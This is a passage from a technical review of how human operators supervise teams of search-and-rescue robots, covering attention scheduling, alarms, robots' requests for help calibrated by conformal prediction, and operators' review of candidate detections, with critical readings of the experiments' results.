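Suppose v is 1 for two robots, A and B. Robot A takes 10 seconds to free and then runs for 60, so its index is 6. Robot B takes 20 seconds to free and then runs for 300, so its index is 15. The operator should help B first, although A is quicker to free. If A is searching a gallery where each second is worth three times as much, its index rises to 18 and the operator should help A first.

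The full method also covers robots that are still working but about to enter difficult ground, where help now may prevent a failure. It needs a further condition, called indexability, which means that the set of situations in which a robot should be left alone never shrinks as the rent rises. Between 94% and nearly 100% of 1,000 randomly generated cases met this condition, depending on how heavily the calculation discounted future costs.

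In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the method's average cost stayed within 13% of the best possible. With larger teams, it beat the obvious rule of helping any stuck robot, chosen at random if there are several. For nine robots and three operators, the method took about two millionths of a second, while a program that looked two steps ahead took about a minute.

No human operators took part in these tests. The calculation assumes that all operators are equally skilled, that each robot's chances of failing are known, and that an operator can switch robots at every step without losing time. The maze experiment suggests that the last assumption is wrong. The method also assumes that stuck robots never free themselves, but 70% did in the earlier example of stalls. An operator following an index that ignored this would attend to robots that were about to recover on their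 own, making more unneeded interventions.

### Exploring and looking for victims

An operator with too many robots could also hand over part of the job. To find out which part, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) split a simulated search of a disaster site into two tasks in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*. One group of participants only directed the robots to explore as much ground as possible. A second group only looked for victims through the cameras of robots that followed fixed paths. A third group did both. All participants supervised teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots.

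Among participants who both explored and looked for victims, performance rose when the team grew from four to eight robots and fell at twelve. Performance per robot fell with each increase in team size, while workload rose. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* reports that with 12 robots, these participants found half as many victims as those who only looked for victims, but explored about as much ground as those who only explored. Exploration therefore seems to have been the bottleneck, since not having to look for victims didn't help people explore more.

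This makes route planning the better task to automate, because the operator is then free to look at pictures. The experiment doesn't show that routes planned by software would be good enough, since its fixed paths resembled paths people had chosen. Software might, for example, drive a robot past a doorway at an angle that gives the camera no useful view.

In a study by Wang and colleagues, 30 pairs of volunteers each supervised 24 simulated robots for 25 minutes. Half of the pairs set waypoints for their robots, and the other half had robots that planned their own routes.

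| Average per pair | Operators set waypoints | Robots planned their own routes |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored | 639 m² | 730 m² |
| Times a victim passed through a camera's view unmarked | 43 | 70 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 19 s | 31 s |

Pairs with self-driving robots found about as many victims per square metre as pairs who set the waypoints themselves, so the computer's routes did no visible harm. The gain came mostly from keeping the robots moving. When operators set the waypoints, between a third and half of each pair's robots were hardly used. About eight received only one set of instructions and about four received none (the paper's discussion gives six and three).

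But the pairs with self-driving robots also overlooked more victims who appeared on camera. Automation had replaced a backlog of robots waiting for commands with a backlog of pictures waiting to be checked. A moving robot keeps producing new scenes, so operators have more chances to miss a victim than when it sits idle. Counting interventions would not reveal these misses, because overlooking a victim triggers no intervention.

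Robots can send still pictures, which the operator can look at later, instead of live video. *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) compared stored panoramas with live video for teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. Operators found as many victims either way, but marked the victims' positions more accurately with live video.

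### Several operators, one team of robots

Two operators with 14 robots can take seven each or share them all. Sharing keeps more robots working because neither operator sits idle while the other has robots waiting. With the times from the queue example, operators with separate teams keep 9.8 robots working in total, and operators who share keep 10.4. However, an operator who shares will more often handle a robot she knows nothing about. If that adds slightly more than two seconds to each interaction, the advantage of sharing disappears.

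Wang and colleagues let each pair of operators decide how to control its 24 robots. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, 12 divided them up and seven mixed the two approaches. The joint pairs found more victims, but eight of the 11 had self-driving robots, compared with three of the 12 that divided theirs, so that comparison partly measures the effect of automation. The joint pairs also found more victims per area explored in an analysis that accounted for automation, which is better evidence for sharing. However, the pairs chose their own method, and people who work well together may be more inclined to share.

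Adding a second operator doesn't necessarily double the number of targets found. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search for simulated explosives, alone or in pairs. In the harder of two tasks, with 14 robots, people working alone found an average of 28 of the 65 explosives, and pairs found 30.5. Most of the explosives were near building entrances, so the second person mainly had the scattered ones left to find.

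People in pairs each controlled over 35% fewer robots than people who worked alone. In the harder task, they also answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported less time pressure. In a search, this spare attention might let someone notice a robot turning back at a curtain, though a team that tried only to maximise fan-out would count it as waste.

Whetten and colleagues also found that pairs who specialised, with one person running most of the mine-clearing robots, found more mines (a correlation of 0.89). They measured specialisation as the difference between the numbers of mine-clearing robots the two people controlled. A pair that hardly used these robots automatically scores low, so part of the correlation may just reflect that pairs find more mines when they use more robots.

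### A hundred robots and more

If one operator supervises 100 robots and each request for help takes her 20 seconds, then by the simple formula each robot must work alone for 33 minutes between requests. If requests come at random and she should have 30% of her time free, that rises to about 46 minutes. Few ground robots could work alone that long in rubble, so one person can supervise 100 of them only if she does not handle them one at a time.

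DARPA's OFFSET program (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tried this outdoors. It aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 drones and ground robots for missions in cities, and held its last field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On one team, a single swarm commander used a virtual-reality display to assign groups of vehicles tasks such as watching a building, while software selected the vehicles and planned their routes. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her co-authors estimated the commander's workload from body sensors during exercises with more than 100 vehicles. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander could still complete missions.

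This shows that one person can direct a very large group, but the evidence comes from very few, highly practised commanders. Workload also doesn't measure missed errors, because a drone that a commander never looks at adds little to their workload even if it is facing a wall.

Group commands also change what an intervention rate means. An order that redirects 40 drones can count as one intervention or as 40, and if it is wrong, it produces 40 errors at once. The failure of a single drone matters less, because software can send another to replace it. In a search, this works only if the system knows which ground the lost drone had not yet covered.

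More recent work mostly concerns smaller teams. The downtime in *MOSAIC*'s lunar rehearsal can't be used to test the queue model because it included waiting for the mission to start. Zhou's 2026 gaze recordings could be more useful, since they show when an operator's attention moves from one robot to the next, whereas the maze model relied on shifts inferred from mouse clicks.

Aviation researchers are studying the same problem, which they call m:N operations: m remote pilots jointly manage N aircraft. NASA's *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (2025) applies queueing theory to the pilots' contact with air traffic control. Another NASA paper reports that operators could focus on only one urgent issue at a time. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the paper's presentation, told Aerospace America that the researchers considered more than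 four aircraft per person problematic.

The limits of four aircraft and a hundred drones per operator are compatible because the two jobs allow different responses to trouble. The swarm commander can accept the loss of a small drone and send another, but a remote pilot has to deal with every emergency, and an aircraft can't stop in flight while the pilot deals with another.

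## Alarms and requests for help from robots

In the queueing examples, a robot joined the operator's queue as soon as it needed help. A real robot joins only when the operator knows about the problem. One of CSIRO's operators noticed a motor fault only when he happened to check on that robot. Robots can shorten this delay by reporting problems themselves. An alarm reports an abnormal state, such as a stall. A help request signals that the robot needs an operator's decision or action, and a robot can send one before anything has gone wrong.

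### From a fault to the operator's queue

To detect its own trouble, a robot compares its sensor readings with the readings it should get if all were well. The robot in the mine might run four checks, here with invented thresholds:

- **Progress:** It has moved less than half a metre towards its waypoint in 10 seconds. If its tracks have meanwhile turned far enough for five metres, they are slipping, as in the mud.
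- **Tilt:** It leans more than 30° to one side. With a centre of mass 30 cm above the ground and 30 cm in from the edge of the tracks, it would tip over at 45°.
- **Position:** Fewer than 60% of its laser points match the map at the place where the software has located it.
- **Confidence:** The software rates its preferred action as hardly more likely to be right than the next best.

A robot need not raise an alarm as soon as a check fails. In the earlier example of stalls, 30% were permanent and the rest cleared by themselves after 10 seconds on average. Over 100 stalls, a robot that reported each one immediately would send 70 unneeded alarms. Waiting 10 seconds would reduce that to 26, and waiting 30 seconds to three or four, but the operator would then learn of all 30 permanent stalls half a minute late. The robot can use the wait to back up or try another route.

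If the problem persists, the robot sends a message with its name, the type of fault, the time and, ideally, a picture. The interface adds the message to a queue and shows the operator either the whole queue or only the top entry. She selects the robot, solves the problem and returns the robot to automatic mode, which clears the alarm. She also needs a way to silence a robot that is beyond repair, because its alarm could otherwise block all the others.

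None of the four checks would have caught the error at the ventilation sheet, because the robot was upright, moving and correctly located, and its software rated the wall as certain.

### All alarms or only the top one

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested such alarms in a simulated search of an office building. *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) compared three displays. The first had no alarms, so operators had to spot failed robots on the map or in the camera pictures. The second listed the state of every robot. The third showed alarms in order of arrival, each appearing only after the operator had dealt with the one before.

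Thirty people with no experience of robot control used each of the three displays for 15 minutes to supervise six robots. Each robot followed a fixed path until a programmed failure, when the operator had to steer it by hand to the next waypoint. Operators also had to find victims in the camera images, with no alarm to alert them, and mark them on the map.

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues expected the two alarm displays to perform equally well, because all the failures were equally hard to repair and the order of repairs should not have mattered. They assumed that software can direct a person's attention to a particular robot without making the person less efficient, which they call the attention scheduling hypothesis.

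| Average per session | No alarms | All alarms | Top alarm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay before operators selected failed robots | 1,210 s | 933 s | 1,120 s |
| Total delay before they selected robots with a victim in view | 1,559 s | 1,303 s | 1,548 s |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 14.9 s | 17.6 s | 16.0 s |

The delays are totals for all six robots, so they can exceed the length of a 900-second session. Showing all alarms cut the delay for failed robots by 277 seconds, or about 5% of the robots' combined time. Operators also reacted sooner to victims, perhaps because they no longer had to check which robots were still moving. Most of these gains disappeared when the display showed only the top alarm.

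The alarms did not help operators find more victims or cover more ground, and workload ratings did not differ significantly. Once they had selected a robot with a victim in view, operators with all alarms took longer to mark the victim than operators without alarms. The summary table in Lewis and colleagues' paper gives the opposite result, listing the display with all alarms as faster.

The differences in delay are also less certain than the reported p-values suggest. The p-values for comparisons between pairs of displays range from 0.021 to 0.041, and the published means and spreads show that they are uncorrected. The usual correction for three comparisons requires a p-value below 0.017, and none of them meets it.

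### The shortest repair first

When repairs differ in length, their order affects the total time robots are out of action. Suppose two robots are waiting, one needing 20 seconds of help and the other 60. If the operator does the short repair first, the robots are out of action for 20 and 80 seconds, or 100 in total. If she does the long one first, they are out for 60 and 80 seconds, or 140 in total. Queueing theory shows that serving the shortest job first gets the most jobs done in a given time.

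In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012), Chien, Lewis and colleagues tested this rule with 30 new participants and eight robots. They used four kinds of failure: a robot stuck on an obstacle, a frozen camera picture, steering commands that took effect two to three seconds late, and a map that no longer showed the robot's position. In a pretest with ten people, the map failure took longest to resolve, and stuck robots and frozen cameras were the easiest. One of the three displays showed all alarms. The other two showed a single alarm, chosen by order of arrival in one and by shortest expected repair time in the other.

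| Average per session | All alarms | Shortest repair first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Distance the robots travelled | 321 m | 310 m | 293 m |
| Victims in view whom the operator did not mark | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Total time from selecting robots to marking victims | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

Operators who worked on the shortest repair first, the best rule in theory, resolved 8% more failures than those who took alarms in order of arrival, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.057). Operators who saw all the alarms and chose for themselves resolved 13% more.

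Operators found nearly the same number of victims under all three displays (p = 0.896), and distance did not differ significantly. But operators who saw all alarms left the most victims unmarked, although the researchers had told them that finding victims was their main task. The many yellow warnings may have drawn their attention to the robots and away from the camera pictures. Operators also reported more frustration with the all-alarms display than with either single-alarm display.

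The same research group drew different conclusions from these data. In 2012, Chien and colleagues wrote that software can schedule operators' attention effectively, because the shortest-first display matched the best one on every measure except missed victims. Scheduling did little harm, but Lewis and colleagues later combined both experiments and concluded that the results fail to confirm the attention scheduling hypothesis, which predicted a benefit.

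### Why scheduling gained so little

Lewis and colleagues suggest that operators benefit from choosing which robot to turn to, and when. Laboratory studies show that people are slower and make more errors just after switching tasks. An operator who makes this choice herself can finish marking a victim before switching, then pick a robot whose surroundings she still remembers. If a display directs her to a robot at the other end of the building, she has to work out its situation from scratch.

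The measurements only partly support the idea that forced switches made operators less efficient. If they did, operators should have taken longer to repair a robot after selecting it, but repair times did not differ significantly between the displays. The delay appeared when operators marked victims, a task for which they could freely choose the robot under all three displays. A forced switch might have a lingering effect on the operator's overall understanding of the search, but the experiments did not measure that separately.

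In a later analysis, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues checked whether operators with a free choice tended to pick nearby robots. They measured the distance on the map between each selected robot and the one selected before it. With six robots, the average was 23.1 units with all alarms and 22.7 with only the top alarm. With eight robots, it was between 42.6 and 45.4 under all three displays, with no significant difference. The distances include switches that operators made to look at victims, which could hide a small effect. They give no sign that closeness explains the advantage of free choice, and the paper leaves the cause unexplained.

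The possible gain may also have been tiny. The order of repairs matters only when at least two robots with different faults are waiting. If this was true for half of the 17 repairs in a session and the repair times differed by 20 seconds, always choosing the right order instead of the wrong one would save 170 of the robots' 7,200 seconds. Taking alarms in order of arrival gets the order right about half the time by chance, so the gain over that method would be little more than 1%. Shortest-first also maximises the number of repairs, which was the operators' secondary task. A rule that took account of victims might sometimes leave a stuck robot waiting while the operator looked at a picture.

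### Alarms that miss and alarms that cry wolf

The robots in these experiments reported every failure and never raised a false alarm. Real detectors miss some failures and raise some false alarms, and designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) describes how an alarm's threshold sets this balance. A tilt alarm set at 15° will warn of nearly every fall, but it will also go off on many harmless slopes.

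The human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on alarms. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well while it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, because the operator learns to respond late or not at all. Missed problems mainly reduce reliance, because the operator goes back to checking the robots herself.

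In the five-probability model, an operator who obeys false alarms intervenes more often when she doesn't need to, which raises f. If she starts to ignore alarms, h falls instead. If an alarm misses problems and she keeps relying on its silence, h also falls. If she stops relying on it, she catches more errors but has less time for other work. False alarms may do more damage overall than misses, since an operator notices every false alarm but may never learn of a miss. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) report that earlier comparisons of alerting systems found false alarms to be the bigger problem.

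Rare problems make false alarms hard to avoid. Let p be the share of minutes in which a robot is in trouble. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

P(trouble | alarm) = p × hit rate / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate]

If a robot is in trouble in 2% of minutes, and its alarm sounds in 95% of those minutes and 5% of the others, only 28% of alarms are genuine. The operator would find nothing wrong after nearly three out of four alarms, even though the manufacturer could truthfully call the alarm 95% accurate. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of genuine alarms to 66%.

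### When half the failures go unreported

Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, repeated the test with alarms that missed problems. Forty-eight students each supervised six robots for 15 minutes. The display showed either all alarms or only the one for the shortest repair. The robots reported either 90% or 50% of their failures and never raised a false alarm. The students knew the alarms were imperfect.

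With the more reliable alarms, operators resolved more failures. More victims also came into view, since the robots spent less time standing still. But *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that operators marked a larger share of the victims in view when the alarms were unreliable (p = 0.019). It suggests that fewer alarms left operators more time for the pictures. Operators with unreliable alarms also tended to select robots through the camera pictures more often, as one would expect if they relied less on the alarms, although this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.070). It may also be easier to mark a large share of the victims when fewer appear.

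Chien and colleagues conclude that the shortest-first display, which showed a single alarm, gave stable results whatever the reliability of the alarms, but the evidence is thin. Reliability had a borderline effect on the share of victims marked when all alarms were displayed (p = 0.051) and no significant effect with the single alarm. That doesn't establish that the displays differ, especially with about a dozen people in each group. There is clearer evidence for the single alarm in the workload ratings. When the alarms were 90% reliable, operators reported less workload with the single alarm than with the full list (p = 0.010).

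The 2018 paper also used a hidden Markov model to look for operators' intentions. This statistical method assumes that people move between unobserved states, each of which makes certain actions more likely. The model used six kinds of mouse click. With the full list, operators typically selected a robot from the alarm panel, steered it by hand, returned it to automatic mode and went back to the panel. When half the failures went unreported, operators went from this cycle back to the camera pictures more often. With the single alarm, the panel hardly featured in the model at either level of reliability.

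Fewer clicks on the single-alarm panel were to be expected, because it offered one robot at a time and the full list offered six. The difference is therefore little evidence that operators ignored the advice, which would be another explanation for the weak effect of scheduling. The "hidden states" add little information beyond the clicks. In one condition, for instance, the state that the researchers labelled "manual" produced a manual steering command 94% of the time.

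### How reliable an aid has to be

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 35 comparisons from 20 studies. They plotted the benefit of each aid against its reliability, and the fitted line crossed zero at about 70%. Below that, people on average did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more under high workload, when people depend more on the aid because they have less time to check it.

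The experiment by Prabhala and Gallimore fits this estimate, since operators correctly identified fewer targets with software that was right half the time than with no software. Bartlett and McCarley's results in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* also fit it, because aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's ability to tell signals from noise. But they also cite recent studies in which people with an aid fell well short of the best performance that its information allowed.

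The 70% figure is an average over different tasks, so it can't serve as the minimum reliability for a search robot. It also depends on what "reliability" means. In the experiment with unreported failures, 50% meant that robots did not report half of their failures, but every alarm was true. Such alarms could only help an operator who kept watching the cameras. If 50% instead means that the aid is wrong half the time, both when there is a failure and when there isn't, its advice is worthless. The experiment had no group without alarms, so it cannot show whether the 50% alarms were better or worse than none.

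At the same level of reliability, false alarms and misses can affect operators differently. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Chen, Barnes and Kenny, tested this in a simulated military mission with RoboLeader, a software agent that helps an operator manage four ground robots by changing their routes as the situation develops. RoboLeader's recommendations were 60% or 90% reliable and prone either to false alarms or to misses. The type of error affected the tasks that required people to scan the display: detecting targets, editing routes and keeping track of the situation.

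Operators with better spatial ability were better at detecting targets and editing routes. Operators' self-rated control of attention mattered more for the side tasks of answering messages and watching gauges. A single threshold for all operators would not account for these differences, nor would a specification that gives an alarm's reliability but not its rates of misses and false alarms.

### Warnings for novices

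More recently, *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings that come before a failure. Novices, mostly students, supervised three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its planned path. Six seconds later it either returned by itself or stopped completely. In half of the sessions, a list beside the map showed a warning as soon as a robot began to drift. Each participant completed four sessions of two and a half minutes. The analysis covers 21 people and excludes one who chose only to watch.

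With six robots, warnings reduced the median number of full stops from two to zero and helped participants respond to a drifting robot about two seconds faster. With three robots, responses were about one second faster, and the number of stops did not change significantly. Participants earned points for every second that a robot stayed on its path. The warnings, which were always correct, raised the average score with six robots by only 172 points out of a possible 9,000.

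More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to send robots back to their paths. One reported losing sight of the other robots. This did little harm in the experiment, because the robots drifted at random and the map could not show which would drift next. In a mine, an operator who watches only the warning list would miss errors like the one at the ventilation sheet.

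About 80% of participants tried to bring drifting robots back themselves instead of waiting to see whether the robots would recover. Yet participants rated the robots as more capable when supervising six than when supervising three. The total number of failures was the same, so each robot in the larger team failed half as often. Operators may therefore place more trust in a robot merely because it belongs to a larger team.

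Novices seem to welcome requests for help from a robot. Most participants in the tunnel experiment at CSIRO preferred that the robot ask, and the test statistic published by Jiang and colleagues implies that this was 16 or 17 of the 27. All but two said that they would help if asked, and those two had no preference. Jiang and colleagues describe the preference as stronger among novices, but the effect of expertise was not significant. The robot in the experiment never asked for help, so participants had not experienced such requests and might have answered differently after an hour of them from six robots.

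### Requests with a limit on errors

The designer of a robot that asks for help when uncertain must choose how uncertain it has to be before it asks. A fixed rule such as "ask below 80% confidence" does not ensure that the robot will ask when it should, because software can be 95% confident and wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, derives the threshold from past cases and a permitted error rate.

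In *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), Allen Ren, Anushri Dixit and colleagues introduced KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model listed possible next actions and gave each a probability. If someone asked the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there was one metal bowl and one plastic bowl, more than one action might remain plausible and the robot would ask for help. A search robot could use the same method at a junction or in front of a hanging sheet.

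The threshold comes from N past situations for which people have recorded the right action:

1. For each situation, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the right action. A high score means that the software was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. With a permitted error rate of ε, take the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
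4. In a new situation, keep every action with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one action remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the operator.

The right action is guaranteed to be among the actions the robot keeps with a probability of at least 1 − ε, if the new situation comes from the same source as the old ones. In that case, the new situation's score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the lowest (N + 1)(1 − ε) scores is at least 1 − ε. Whenever it is among them, the robot keeps the right action.

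Suppose a mine robot has 99 past situations and now faces a ventilation sheet. Its software gives 62% to pushing through, 25% to turning back, 8% to waiting and 5% to looking for a way round. The thresholds in the table are invented.

| Permitted error rate | Rank of the score used | Keep actions with at least | Actions kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90th of 99 | 30% | Push through | Acts alone |
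| 5% | 95th of 99 | 20% | Push through, turn back | Asks |
| 1% | 99th of 99 | 4% | All four | Asks |

When the permitted error rate ε is lower, the robot keeps more actions and so asks for help more often. Below 1%, the rank would exceed 99, and the robot would have to keep every action and ask every time. More requests mean that one operator can supervise fewer robots. Suppose each robot makes a decision every 18 seconds, and cutting ε from 10% to 5% raises the share of decisions at which it asks from 15% to 30%. It then works alone for 60 seconds between requests instead of 120. If each request takes 20 seconds, the simple fan-out formula gives four robots per operator instead of seven.

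The guarantee limits errors as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot asks for help, so the error rate among its unaided actions can be higher. If the robot acts alone at 40% of decisions and makes unnoticed errors at 10% of all decisions, a quarter of its unaided actions are wrong. The 10% is also an average over easy and hard places. The rate could be 5% in dry galleries, where the robot makes four-fifths of its decisions, and 30% in dusty ones. The guarantee holds only if the operator chooses correctly when asked.

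The risk of excluding the right action at some point grows with the length of a mission. If a robot has a 90% chance of keeping the right action among its options at each of ten independent decisions, it has only a 35% chance of doing so at all ten. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences of actions, scoring each sequence by its worst step.

### Why a disaster site can void the guarantee

The ranking argument fails if the new situations differ systematically from the old ones. Suppose a team calibrates its robot in office buildings, where a solid surface across a corridor is always a wall. In the mine, the software gives "push through" a probability of 2%, so the robot drops this action, keeps only "turn back" and acts alone. If half of the decisions in the mine involve such unfamiliar situations, and the robot drops the right action in 60% of those, its overall error rate is 35% instead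 of 10%. The robot may not ask for help more often to compensate. If its software is confidently wrong, it can make fewer requests than in a familiar place, and supervisors can mistake this for good performance.

The team could recalibrate on site, but the method needs a minimum number of labelled decisions before it can exclude any action: 9 for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. At one decision every two minutes, 19 labels take 38 minutes, and an operator has to provide all of them while people wait for rescue. The labels must also come from terrain similar to what the robots have yet to search.

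Later work adjusts the threshold during use. Michelle Zhao and colleagues, in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2025), let a robot arm learn from an expert who corrects it only some of the time. The method widens the range of uncertainty when the expert's action falls outside it and narrows the range when the action falls inside. In its simplest form, such a rule changes the threshold q after each labelled decision:

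New q = old q + γ × (error − ε)

where "error" is 1 if the robot had dropped the right action and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.10, each error raises q by 0.045 and each success lowers it by 0.005. If q starts at 0.70, the mine robot must make at least seven such errors before it keeps an action with a probability of 2%. The rule controls the average error rate over a long period, which is little comfort if the first wrong turn hides the missing miners. It also learns nothing from an error that nobody notices.

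In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Chen Xu and colleagues calibrate an alarm using only successful runs of a robot arm. The alarm sounds when the robot's behavior departs too far from those runs. The permitted error rate limits how often the alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded, which helps keep operators responding to it, but does not limit how many failures it misses. Calibrating without failure data suits rescue robots because teams have few recordings of disasters. But a successful run in a collapsed mine may look very different from one in a clean test tunnel, and an alarm calibrated in the tunnel could then sound constantly in the mine.

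## Reviewing what the robots think they have found

An operator can usually resolve an alarm about a stuck robot by checking the robot's position. A candidate detection is harder to judge because she has little more than a picture to work from.

The chain calculation from the mine example gives a 65% chance of finding a missing person when the chances are 90% for coverage, 80% for detection and 90% for acceptance. If the engineers lower the detector's threshold so that it flags 95% of the people in view, it also flags many more rocks. If the operator, who has to work through all the flags, then accepts only 75% of the genuine ones, the chance of finding the person falls slightly, to 64% (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.75).

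With the lower threshold, the detector misses a quarter as many people as before, but the team finds slightly fewer because the operator's acceptance of genuine flags drops to 75%. The lower threshold helps only if the operator accepts more than 76% of them. The drop is hypothetical, but people do miss more when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, observers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

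### Sensitivity, threshold and base rate

A detector gives every picture a score and flags those that score above a threshold. Pictures of people score higher on average than empty ones, but the two groups overlap, so lowering the threshold to find more people also flags more empty pictures. In signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Engineers can change the threshold in a moment, but increasing sensitivity takes a better camera or better training.

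If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, and the threshold lies k standard deviations above the average for empty pictures, then

Share of people flagged = Φ(d′ − k)

Share of empty pictures flagged = Φ(−k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A detector that flags 80% of people and 1% of empty pictures has a d′ of 3.17. Lowering its threshold until it flags 95% of people raises the share of empty pictures flagged to 6.4%.

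The base rate, or the share of pictures that show a target, also affects how many flags are genuine. It is usually low. Even in a drone trial with people placed in the search area, most pictures showed nobody, according to *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025). The table assumes 10,000 pictures, 20 of which show a person.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
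|---|---|---|
| Pictures of people flagged | 16 | 19 |
| Empty pictures flagged | 100 | 638 |
| Share of flags that are genuine | 14% | 3% |
| Review time at 5 seconds per flag | 10 minutes | 55 minutes |

Most flags are false at either threshold, because there are 499 empty pictures for every one that shows a person. The best threshold depends on this ratio and on what the errors cost. With a base rate of p, the detector should flag a picture if

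P(score | person) / P(score | empty) > (1 − p)/p × cost of a false flag / cost of a miss

If a miss and a false flag were equally bad, this detector should flag only 35% of the people, but if a miss is a thousand times as bad, it should flag 96%.

### When a human check pays

*Optimal collaboration in human-robot target recognition systems* (Bechar, Edan and Meyer, 2006) defined and tested four ways of dividing target recognition between a person and a robot. At the first level, the person finds all the targets alone. At the second, the robot recommends targets, and the person confirms the correct ones and adds any the robot missed. At the third, the robot's marks stand unless the person cancels them, and the person still adds missed targets. At the fourth, the robot works alone. The second level requires the person's approval and the third allows a veto, which is also the difference between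 levels five and six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2009), in *An Objective Function to Evaluate Performance of Human–Robot Collaboration*, compare the levels by their expected value:

Expected value = hits + correct rejections − misses − false alarms − cost of time and operation

Each of the first four terms is the expected number of such cases multiplied by the gain or loss from one of them. When a person and a robot work together, the chance of a hit is

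P(hit) = r × a + (1 − r) × u

where r is the chance that the robot flags a target, a the chance that the person accepts the flag, and u the chance that she finds a target the robot missed. With r = 0.8 and a = 0.9, an operator who sees only flagged pictures finds 72% of the targets in view. If she also finds half of those the robot missed, the figure rises to 82%. MARBLE's supervisor found five of the team's 18 artifacts in this way. In the example above, though, looking through the unflagged pictures at five seconds each would take almost 14 hours.

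The same reasoning shows when it pays to have a person check every flag. Let π be the share of flags that are genuine, V the value of acting on a genuine flag, C the cost of acting on a false one and t the cost of a review. The reviewer accepts genuine flags with probability a and false ones with probability e. Acting on every flag without a check is worth πV − (1 − π)C per flag, and checking first is worth πaV − (1 − π)eC − t. The check therefore pays if

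(1 − π)(1 − e)C > π(1 − a)V + t

The left side is the wasted effort the reviewer prevents. The right side is the loss from genuine flags she rejects, plus her time.

Suppose a false flag sends rescuers on a 30-minute detour, a find is worth 600 minutes of their time, and a review takes six seconds. If the reviewer accepts 90% of genuine flags and 10% of false ones (a = 0.9, e = 0.1), reviewing is worthwhile when fewer than about 31% of flags are genuine. If a find is worth ten times as much, the limit falls to about 4%, because wrongly rejecting one person then outweighs many detours. When the target is highly valuable and visits are quick, it may be better for the reviewer to rank the flags than to reject any, provided the rescuers can get to them all. With 100 false flags, each detour also delays every later visit, so C, the time lost to a false flag, is more than 30 minutes.

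C rises steeply if rescuers have to walk under an unsafe roof. *Performance analysis of a human-Robot collaborative target recognition system* examines the time and operating costs in Bechar's formula and finds two types of system, one that concentrates on avoiding false alarms and one on detecting targets. A mine rescue may need the first type when deciding whether to send people in, and the second when deciding whether to send a robot to take another picture.

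### Forty-five reports for forty artifacts

DARPA discouraged false reports in the Subterranean Challenge by limiting each team to 45 reports for the 40 artifacts in the final, and to 40 reports for 20 artifacts in the earlier circuit rounds. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* describes how CSIRO's team dealt with the limit.

The team set a low detection threshold because its detectors performed less well in places that were not in their training data, and a higher threshold would have missed too many objects. Reports of every detection from several robots would have overwhelmed the operator, so in the final, software on each robot tracked detections by their position in space. This greatly reduced the number of candidates sent to the base station. For each remaining candidate, the operator checked that the picture showed the reported object and that its position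 on the map made sense. She then sent the report to DARPA's server, which immediately returned whether the report had scored.

Tracking can reduce detection errors as well as remove duplicates. If a detector flags a real object in 60% of frames and a given rock in 5%, software that reports only what the detector has flagged in at least two of five frames will report 91% of the objects and 2.3% of the rocks. Both figures are better than those for a single frame. This calculation, which is not CSIRO's own method, assumes that the frames are independent, but the detector may flag a backpack-shaped rock in all five.

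The cap on reports was less strict than it looks. A team that found all 40 artifacts could make only five wrong reports, but the top score was 23, which left room for 22 wrong reports. The operator couldn't know this at the start, so each early mistake might still have lost the team a point later. The server's reply also helped, because the operator could see from it whether a report needed correcting. In a real mine, she would learn this only when someone reached the spot.

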